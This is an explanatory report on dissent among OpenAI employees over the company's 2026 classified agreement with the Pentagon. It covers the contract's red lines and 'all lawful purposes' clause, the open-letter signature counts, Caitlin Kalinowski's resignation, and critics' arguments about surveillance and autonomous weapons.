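# Employee dissent at OpenAI over its 2026 classified agreement with the Pentagon

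## The agreement and OpenAI's earlier military work

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to let the US military use its AI models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the agreement a few hours after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the models of a rival, Anthropic. Anthropic had insisted on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons, and some OpenAI employees had already taken its side. Over the following days, some employees criticised the agreement in public posts and press interviews, and a senior member of the robotics team resigned. Others defended the agreement.

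The customer was the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two phrases recur throughout the dispute. A company's "red lines" are the uses of its models that it says it will not allow. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the deal, lists three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The Pentagon's condition, "all lawful purposes," is that it can use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. In *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026), Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that contractors don't usually get to tell the department how to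 use their products, because it would then have to negotiate use cases for every contract.

OpenAI's agreement contains both red lines and an "all lawful purposes" term, which are hard to reconcile. A red line adds something to the law only if it rules out a use that the law would permit, and a supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" seems to have agreed not to rule out any such use. Much of the argument among OpenAI's staff was about whether the agreement could have both.

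OpenAI answered that it did not depend on the contract alone. It said it would run the models only in cloud data centres, never on "edge" devices such as drones or aircraft. It would also keep control of its safety stack, which consists of training models to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen what users ask, and review by staff. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military.

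The company has published only a few paragraphs of the contract. Much of the other evidence comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept, which obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, often heavily redacted, on the military's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) includes a clause from OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February allowing the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US military operations).

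### Military work before the agreement

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Pentagon could still access the company's models through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's version of the service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. The claim that the military was using the models during the ban therefore rests on WIRED's sources.

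OpenAI then removed the ban without announcing it. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI had rewritten the policy page, dropping the phrase but keeping a rule against harming people that gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first described the rewrite as an attempt at universal principles that are easy to remember, and declined to say whether the rule on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he explained that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some OpenAI employees learned of the change from the press, according to Zeff.

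Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked at OpenAI, told The Intercept at the time that the old policy clearly disallowed military work, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Her reading has held up well, since two years later the Pentagon was asking for the same standard under the name of "all lawful purposes". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that the new rule about weapons, if read narrowly, also left room for work on the command and control systems that weapons depend on.

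OpenAI's technology moved into defence work soon afterwards, at first through other companies. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analysis contractor Palantir formed a partnership to offer AI services to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, with GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's main models, at its centre (Fortune, 2024). On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced its own partnership with Anduril, a defence contractor. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones, so that they could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

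Employees objected on internal forums the same day, in messages seen by The Washington Post and summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Staff doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to shooting down drones, and asked what would stop the military from using it against aircraft with people in them. One employee accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about its reputation. Some supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, that democratically elected governments ought to have the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the US also arms authoritarian allies. Zeff reported that a few dozen employees joined a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss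 their concerns. OpenAI went ahead with the deal, but the questions of whether a stated limit would hold, and who would notice if it didn't, came up again in 2026.

OpenAI then contracted directly with the Pentagon. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot programme worth up to $200 million and described it in administrative terms: better health care for service members and their families, easier handling of purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon described the work more broadly, so an employee who relied on OpenAI's post would have had a rather mild picture of it. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that the contract covers frontline warfighting as well as back-office work, and paperwork that The Intercept later obtained supports this. Under the contract, OpenAI agreed to build prototypes that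 would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to do the same in contracts of the same size.

In that post, OpenAI wrote that all uses under the pilot had to be consistent with its usage policies, so the company's own rules still applied, at least formally.

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, "supporting all lawful uses". The company had deliberated for months over whether employees would accept the decision, according to people briefed on the matter who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Albergotti described a compromise in which OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause but kept the model's standard guardrails,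 so that it could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had accepted the same clause and had also removed some restrictions from their models. Some OpenAI employees, however, wanted the company on the platform so that xAI's model, Grok, would not gain an advantage.

ChatGPT was only announced for GenAI.mil in February, although some accounts from the spring treat it as already in service. It went live on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, as Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) and Military Times (2026) both reported. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on that platform for combat. So when employees argued over the classified agreement in late February and March, nobody had seen how OpenAI's safeguards worked on GenAI.mil, even for paperwork.

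Meanwhile, on 6 February, OpenAI signed a document agreeing to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. The copy of that version that the Pentagon released to The Intercept includes "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this copy was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon now agrees, but its lawyer had first confirmed the copy as the executed version and withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Neither side had supplied the correct text by September, when The Intercept published this account in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI promised them.

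### Anthropic's dispute and OpenAI's entry

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety issues, was the first of the four companies to be cleared for classified systems. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a follow-up contract that would allow "all lawful purposes" on those systems. Anthropic would sign only if the contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed on that point. Defence officials said that they intended neither use and that law and policy already barred both. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with AI, which could greatly extend what an agency learns from data it collects legally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that current models were not reliable enough for either use. The Pentagon set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February and threatened to compel the company under the Korean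 War-era Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its conditions. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase out existing use. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's use in defence work and had previously been used for foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October. The question of a rehearing by the full court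 was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

By its own account, OpenAI had earlier held back from a contract for classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. The evening before Anthropic's deadline, Altman told staff in a memo that the company would seek a deal covering "any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes the passage. Altman also wrote that he hoped to "help de-escalate things". OpenAI later said that it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told officials that Anthropic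 did not deserve the designation.

The first reports conflicted on whether OpenAI had won limits that Anthropic could not get or accepted terms that Anthropic had turned down. Altman said that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement included them. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said OpenAI and xAI had taken the same compromise "that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". Axios's *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* quotes a source familiar with the agreement as saying that its restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy, and that nobody had meant to invent new legal standards. If so, the wording did little to address Anthropic's complaint about gaps in existing law, and OpenAI would have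 to defend the agreement mostly on the basis of its technical controls.

### Chronology

Published dates for some of the main events of the following week differ by a day. Bond and Brumfiel place Altman's memo on Thursday evening, while Axios calls it an overnight memo on Friday. Altman announced the agreement late on Friday in the US, when it was already Saturday in Europe. The dates below are US dates.

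- 26 February (Thursday): Altman tells staff in an evening memo that OpenAI will seek a classified deal with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- 27 February (Friday): He tells an afternoon all-hands meeting, to which the company invites all employees, that a deal is emerging, as reported by Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*; he announces it on X that night.
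- 28 February (Saturday): OpenAI publishes its account of the terms, and executives defend the deal in a public question session on X that weekend.
- 2 March (Monday): OpenAI and the Pentagon amend the agreement to add explicit wording on domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies.
- 3 March (Tuesday): At a second all-hands meeting Altman tells staff that operational decisions belong to the Pentagon, according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026), which draws on a transcript seen by CNBC.
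- 7 March (Saturday): Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, announces her resignation on "principle", a story carried the next day in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

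## How many employees objected, and how strong the evidence is

Kalinowski resigned over the agreement, and a few of her colleagues criticised it under their own names. It is much harder to tell how many others agreed. About 100 OpenAI employees, roughly 2% of the staff, signed an open letter against the Pentagon's demands, but most signed before OpenAI announced its deal. Evidence about everyone else comes mainly from press interviews, and CNN's report on the mood inside the company relies heavily on one unnamed employee.

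### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The letter was online by Thursday 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline. It was addressed to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, which were both negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work. The signers wrote that the Pentagon wanted the two companies to accept what Anthropic had refused, and was playing on each one's fear that the other would give in first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, the letter asked the leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. It did not ask either company to stay out of classified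 work.

According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signer was a current employee and let signers keep their names off the public list, as about half had done as of 27 February. Outsiders can check the named signers but have to trust the organisers about the rest.

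Several people counted the OpenAI signatures as they came in. The table below combines figures from Axios, Silberling's *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (2026), and *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The last row is a tally that one reader, Imustaskforhelp, posted on the forum Hacker News in *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*.

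| When | OpenAI signers | Google signers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 40 | over 160 | Axios |
| 27 February, before Anthropic's deadline | over 60 | over 300 | Silberling |
| 28 February, the day after the agreement | 93 | 573 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| Early March | 98 | not given | Imustaskforhelp |

More than 60 of the 98 had therefore signed before Anthropic's deadline passed, so fewer than 40 could have signed in response to the agreement. The number is probably lower because Altman announced the deal late on Friday, and some of the 93 would have signed earlier that day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reports that 96 employees had signed before the announcement. That figure can't be quite right if the total was still 93 on Saturday, but it is also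 consistent with most employees having signed before the announcement.

After Saturday the number of OpenAI signers hardly changed, despite criticism of the deal, while the number at Google kept growing. Observer's *Sam Altman Caught in Fallout From Dario Amodei’s Pentagon Standoff* (2026) gives a joint total of roughly 950 on 3 March, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) gives nearly 900 a week later. At least one of these figures must be imprecise, since the total should not fall while the letter is gaining names. On either figure, the number of Google signers had risen by around 40% or more since 28 February. Almost everyone at OpenAI who was willing to sign may already have done so. The letter had also lost much of its purpose there, because its signers were asking leaders to hold out in a negotiation that OpenAI had just concluded.

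About nine in ten of the signers worked at Google, so the joint total, which many reports led with, is a poor guide to opinion at OpenAI. Observer also reported a separate statement by worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft "representing 700,000 employees," a figure that has no bearing on opinion at OpenAI.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. If that figure is right, the 98 signers were 2.2% of the staff. Axios said only that OpenAI had "fewer than 10,000" employees, and even at 10,000 the share would be about 1%. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, about 0.4% of nearly 200,000 employees signed. At 2.2%, OpenAI employees were around five times as likely to sign as Alphabet employees, but this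 comparison exaggerates the difference because many people at Alphabet do not work on AI.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a later petition about the pace of AI development. That is four times as many as signed the February letter about the Pentagon. OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000 people by the end of 2026, so the 394 were probably between 5% and 9% of the staff at the time. The two petitions asked for different things, and events overtook the February letter within about a day. Still, the later petition shows that several hundred OpenAI employees have been willing to sign a petition about AI policy.

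### Why a signature was not a vote on the agreement

Axios had counted more than 40 OpenAI signatures on the letter by the evening before Altman announced the agreement. Some coverage nonetheless makes the letter look like a protest against OpenAI's deal. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, wrongly states that the letter emerged hours after the announcement.

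Employees who signed on Thursday and Friday could do so without defying their leadership, because they were asking for roughly the limits that Altman proposed in his Thursday memo. On Friday morning he told CNBC that he didn't "personally think the Pentagon should be threatening DPA against these companies" (the Defense Production Act). Silberling also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to CNN that the company shared Anthropic's red lines.

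Signers of the letter could reasonably have disagreed about whether the agreement met their request. Altman said that it contained both limits, and a signer who believed him could conclude that OpenAI had complied. But the signers had also asked the companies to stand together, and OpenAI settled with the Pentagon on the day that the Pentagon moved against Anthropic for refusing its terms. A signer who cared most about solidarity had good reason to be angry, regardless of the contract's terms. No published account shows how the signers divided.

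The count could also miss opponents of the deal. An employee who had no strong view on Thursday but disliked the terms OpenAI published on Saturday had little reason to sign a letter about the earlier demands. The number of employees who opposed the agreement could therefore be higher or lower than 98.

### The letter about Anthropic's designation

A second letter, *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, dealt with the government's treatment of Anthropic. It was written in the name of founders, engineers, investors and executives in the American technology industry. It asked the Pentagon to withdraw the supply-chain risk designation and resolve the dispute through ordinary commercial channels, and asked Congress to examine whether the government should use such powers against an American company. The signers believed the government was free to drop a supplier that refused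 its terms, but not to retaliate against it.

MeriTalk lists OpenAI among the employers of the letter's signers, along with Slack, IBM, Cursor and Salesforce Ventures. Gizmodo reports that many OpenAI employees signed, including vice presidents and department heads, but it gives no names or number. The claim about vice presidents appears to come only from Gizmodo. One signer, who posted *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI safety is a common topic, wrote that a signature would be "especially impactful" from someone at a leading AI lab other than Anthropic.

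Even if Gizmodo is right, these signatures are not evidence that senior staff opposed the agreement. The letter does not mention surveillance, weapons or OpenAI's contract. It describes the normal course after a failed negotiation as "to part ways and work with a competitor", which the Pentagon had just done by turning to OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders had told officials that Anthropic did not deserve the designation, so a vice president could sign without contradicting company policy. The same caution applies to the more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who supported Anthropic in a court brief in March.

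### The mood inside the company

Gold's CNN article, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, describes how employees felt in the first days of March. Her main source is a current employee who spoke anonymously. The employee said that many at OpenAI "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon and were frustrated with how OpenAI had handled its own contract. According to the employee, many also saw a need to support the government while the US competes with China in AI, but felt that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. The employee partly blamed "how it was perceived, how it was communicated".

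The employee's criticism, as Gold reports it, is milder than the headline. It concerns haste, communication and the handling of the negotiations, and nobody in this part of the account argues that OpenAI should refuse military work. The letter had been similarly narrow. But "many" is one person's impression of a company of 4,500, and Gold does not say what job the employee had or how many colleagues they had spoken to.

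Gold also reports that by Tuesday 3 March some employees were annoyed that observers were treating Anthropic as heroic, when it had worked for years with the Pentagon and the contractor Palantir and had attracted little scrutiny. She does not attribute this to a particular source. It is compatible with the respect for Anthropic that her anonymous employee described, since people can admire a company's stand and still resent the praise it gets. She also mentions two researchers, Aidan McLaughlin and Jasmine Wang, who had posted their doubts publicly. Others publicly defended the contract, including Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's staff, whose defence appears in Business Insider's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*.

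Gold's report opens with messages chalked on the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on Monday 2 March, such as "Where are your redlines?" Activists wrote them, though they are easy to mistake for a staff protest. *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*, The Atlantic's report, describes a handful of people kneeling with coloured chalk, including Niki Dupuis, the founder of an AI start-up. Gold writes that many people inside the building shared some of the protesters' feelings, and her evidence is the interview and the public posts.

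### Departures

Kalinowski is the only employee known to have resigned and given the agreement as a reason. She had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, Nolan reports. Three days after she resigned, Nolan wrote that the company had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, so others may have left without publicly saying why.

Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, left for Anthropic in the same week. His departure doesn't belong in a count of resignations over the Pentagon agreement, although the timing made it look like a protest. In a statement carried in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he said that he wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards. He said he was "incredibly proud" of his work at OpenAI, and that many of the people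 he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years. He also looked forward to supporting his friends there "at this important time". That may have been partly a reference to Anthropic's fight with the government, but he did not mention the agreement.

OpenAI fired Wang much later, around the end of September 2026, along with two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the company told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, and Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. None of this reporting connects the firings with the Pentagon agreement. Wang had publicly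 asked in March for independent lawyers to examine the contract, and she stayed at the company for more than six months afterwards.

### Leaks and the lack of a staff poll

Leaks provide much better evidence of what Altman told employees than of what employees thought. Axios saw his memo of 26 February, and The Atlantic's reporter obtained a copy and described it as widely leaked. CNBC saw a transcript of the all-hands meeting on 3 March. McLaughlin called the internal discussion "overwhelming", which suggests there was a lot of it but doesn't show how opinion divided. During the argument over Anduril in 2024, by contrast, The Washington Post saw employees' posts on internal forums. CNN's account of the 2026 dispute quotes no such posts.

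Anonymous interviews may also overstate dissent, because employees who are upset have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content or indifferent. Fear of the employer could have the opposite effect by keeping critics quiet. Some evidence suggests that this fear was limited in March. McLaughlin, while criticising the deal, wrote that he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind". After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had an interest in drawing a sharp contrast with their own treatment, but Wang's experience in the spring supports their account. They also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, silence about the agreement since October is weaker evidence of what employees think than silence in March was.

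Nobody appears to have published a survey of OpenAI's staff about the agreement, or a count of those who left because of it. Later reporting on dissent at the company is evidence that staff went on challenging their leaders, but it concerns other subjects and does not measure opinion on the Pentagon contract. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages about a dispute involving Greg Brockman, the company's president, and a company post on AI policy. Inc. (2026), citing an analysis of federal records, reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to three candidates. Sneha Revanur, who heads the AI policy group Encode, told Inc. that the donations suggested employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

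Tetley reports that OpenAI planned to add about 3,500 people during 2026, so a few dozen resignations over the agreement would not be noticeable in the company's total headcount.

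## What the objecting employees argued

The few OpenAI employees who criticised the agreement under their own names did not all object to the same thing. Some thought its terms were too weak, because the Pentagon could still do anything the law allows. Others objected mainly that OpenAI had made the agreement in a few days, explained it poorly, and not had the contract independently checked. These complaints call for different remedies, because stronger wording would address the weak terms but not the complaint that OpenAI settled such questions in a hurry.

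Palazzolo, in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action*, describes current and former employees airing their concerns on social media around Monday 2 March. Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin posted before Altman announced the amendment that Monday night, so they were judging the original agreement. Jasmine Wang, Noam Brown and Caitlin Kalinowski spoke after the announcement.

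### The charge of "window dressing"

Gao works on alignment at OpenAI, trying to keep increasingly powerful models in line with users' intentions and human values. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Gao criticised the company on X for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then making it seem that there were further restrictions. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes him calling the contract's guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing".

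That is a conclusion, and the press quoted little of the reasoning behind it. A fuller version appears in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog who do not work for any major AI company and who consulted an expert in national security law. Zvi (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reproduces the contract wording that the argument depends on. Put together, it runs as follows:

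1. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes.
2. The limits that follow refer back to law and Pentagon policy. The contract stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws it has just listed.
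3. Law and policy permit some of what OpenAI's red lines are supposed to exclude. For example, an agency can buy data about Americans from companies and analyse it in bulk.
4. The limits therefore prohibit little that was not already prohibited, and they give no protection in the cases where a red line would matter.

Nobody disputes the first step. The second holds for the paragraphs that OpenAI published, though other parts of the contract could add to them. The third is more contentious. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale, but Understanding AI cites a 2021 report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' smartphone location data without a warrant. If that report is right, the third step is true for at least one important kind of surveillance.

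The argument is only about the contract, and OpenAI had said from the start that it was also relying on its technical controls. The Astral Codex Ten post allows for this. Its writers could not see how OpenAI would enforce its red lines without the right to block some lawful uses, and they wanted to see the clause granting that right. So a critic could accept all four steps and still think that the models would refuse to take part in mass surveillance. If they did refuse, Gao's charge would be true of the contract but not of the whole arrangement.

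The amendment also weakened the argument by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data. A critic repeating Gao's charge about the amended agreement would have to show that the new clause is narrower than it looks, or focus on autonomous weapons, which the amendment did not cover.

McLaughlin, a research scientist, was less specific. "i personally don't think this deal was worth it," he wrote on the Monday morning, in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views. The press accounts give no reason for his view. "Worth it" suggests that he saw some benefit in the deal but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. Those drawbacks could have been weak terms, the harm to Anthropic or the damage to OpenAI's reputation. He objected to the deal itself and not just to how it was handled, which puts him closer to Gao than to Kalinowski, but his post doesn't show that he agreed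 with Gao's reading of the contract. He also praised the freedom to speak at OpenAI, so he wasn't accusing the company of suppressing disagreement.

### What former staff added

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. Colleagues often asked for her feedback on the company's military usage policies. She published *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* on the weekend of the agreement, but she wrote most of it before reading OpenAI's published terms. She based it only on public reporting, so it is not evidence of what the contract contains, though she knew from experience how OpenAI wrote its rules on military use.

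Her main addition to the argument about "all lawful purposes" was that governments can reinterpret the law. She cited the Bush administration's legal memos on torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of people killed by drone strikes. A supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" therefore accepts more than the law as an outsider would read it, including the risk that government lawyers will interpret the law more permissively later. Employees of several AI companies had asked her whether the phrase protected well enough against misuse. She answered that it depends, and that they had to decide whether they trusted their leaders to respond well if something went wrong.

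Shoker saw a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Militaries and governments have not agreed on what adequate human supervision of such weapons means in practice, so a promise of human control leaves a lot undefined. In a note added after reading OpenAI's statement, she emphasised the word "direct" in its promise that nobody would use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". She expected OpenAI to accept its models being part of such a system and to look for an acceptable role for them within it.

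Shoker's example was a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. Bloomberg had reported in February that the trial used OpenAI's open-source models, and a company spokesperson had said that this use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker thought the policy could be read in at least two ways. The model turned spoken commands into digital ones, so it is a voice tool if considered by itself, but it helps to operate a weapon if one considers the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. "The least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger," she wrote. She then asked whether accepting "all lawful purposes" had changed the policy on that trial, which OpenAI's announcement did not make clear.

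Shoker also thought this vagueness was deliberate. She said AI companies write loose policies and change them often to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. She made the same point about OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters's statement to The Verge that the Pentagon could not use the system to analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) reports her reply that such modifiers are not a complete prohibition. She said they also allow leaders "not to lie to their employees" if the Pentagon uses a model legally without the leaders' knowledge. For example, an executive could truthfully tell staff that the contract rules out "unconstrained" monitoring while the Pentagon did some monitoring with constraints.

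At least some of these modifiers have an innocent explanation, because a contract that banned all analysis of personal information would block ordinary work. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, claimed that Anthropic's wording would have prevented staff from searching LinkedIn. He had an interest in making Anthropic's demands look absurd, but a contract does need to distinguish a background check from mass surveillance. Shoker's complaint is stronger against OpenAI's explanation than against the modifiers themselves, because the company could have told its staff which uses the contract allowed and which it banned.

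Shoker did not present Anthropic as a model either. She thought its commitments could also change, because Amodei had left open the use of fully autonomous weapons once they became reliable.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote more bluntly on X that "in light of what external lawyers and the Pentagon are saying", employees should assume by default that OpenAI had "caved + framed it as not caving". In his view, the few published paragraphs were not enough to show otherwise. He added that OpenAI had "screwed Anthropic while framing it as helping them".

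His second accusation concerns both the effect of OpenAI's negotiations and Altman's honesty about his motives. Understanding AI argues that drafting a contract with OpenAI at the same time gave the Pentagon more leverage over Anthropic. That seems right, because a customer with another supplier ready to sign has less need to compromise. It is much less clear whether Altman was dishonest. Zvi, who is very critical of how OpenAI described the contract, nevertheless believes that Altman was trying to calm the dispute, so OpenAI could have undercut Anthropic without meaning to.

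### Kalinowski's resignation

Kalinowski announced her resignation five days after the amendment. Before joining OpenAI, she had helped design Apple's laptops and then moved to Meta, where she worked on virtual reality headsets and led the development of augmented reality glasses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) calls her the company's most senior hardware executive, although Michigan Public lists her as a "member of technical staff". Her team's laboratory in San Francisco employed about 100 people to collect data for training a robotic arm to do household tasks. Since that work is civilian, her own project does not appear to be why she left.

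She began her statement by accepting that AI has "an important role in national security". She then wrote that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post, she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and wrote that the issues were "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed". According to Michigan Public, she thought OpenAI had not defined the guardrails well enough before it announced the deal.

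In her statement, she complained that OpenAI had not thought for long enough about the two things she named. She did not write that the agreement allowed either of them. Several reports treated her resignation as a protest against military AI, which the statement doesn't support. She also said that the decision was about "principle, not people", and that she had deep respect for Altman and was proud of what the team had built.

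Still, her objection was partly about substance. "Without judicial oversight" is a stricter test than "unlawful", because an agency may be able to buy location records legally without asking a court. If OpenAI had adopted her wording as a red line, it would have had to forbid some lawful surveillance, which Gao's side argues the original contract failed to do. Kalinowski held both objections and told readers which one came first.

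The dispute had little to do with a general willingness to work for the military. Boaz Barak defended the agreement, yet he sounds more reluctant to do military work than Kalinowski, who resigned over it. He wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that he would rather OpenAI worked on purely beneficial or even commercial applications before anything related to weapons or spying, and that if some company had to do that work, he would have preferred it to be another one.

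The evidence that OpenAI hurried is strong. According to Zvi, it began negotiating on 25 February, two days before it signed. Understanding AI cites a New York Times report that the two sides had a rough framework within a day. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

The amendment is some evidence that the haste made the terms worse, though this is harder to show. The new wording covered commercially acquired data, an issue on which Anthropic's talks had reportedly broken down the week before. The Pentagon accepted it within days, so OpenAI might well have got it into the original agreement by negotiating longer. But the Pentagon may have given way only because of the public backlash, in which case a slower and quieter negotiation would not have helped.

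### Wang's request for independent lawyers

Wang responded to the amendment by asking for "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language, without claiming that the wording was bad. Gold reports that she later reposted legal analyses, some supporting OpenAI's claim to have secured its red lines and others criticising the wording as "weasel language".

*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other OpenAI staff, along with independent analysts, made a similar proposal. They called for outside lawyers to review the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. Unlike OpenAI's own lawyers, these lawyers would be independent of the company that negotiated the deal. They would need to read the whole contract because an unpublished clause could weaken a published one.

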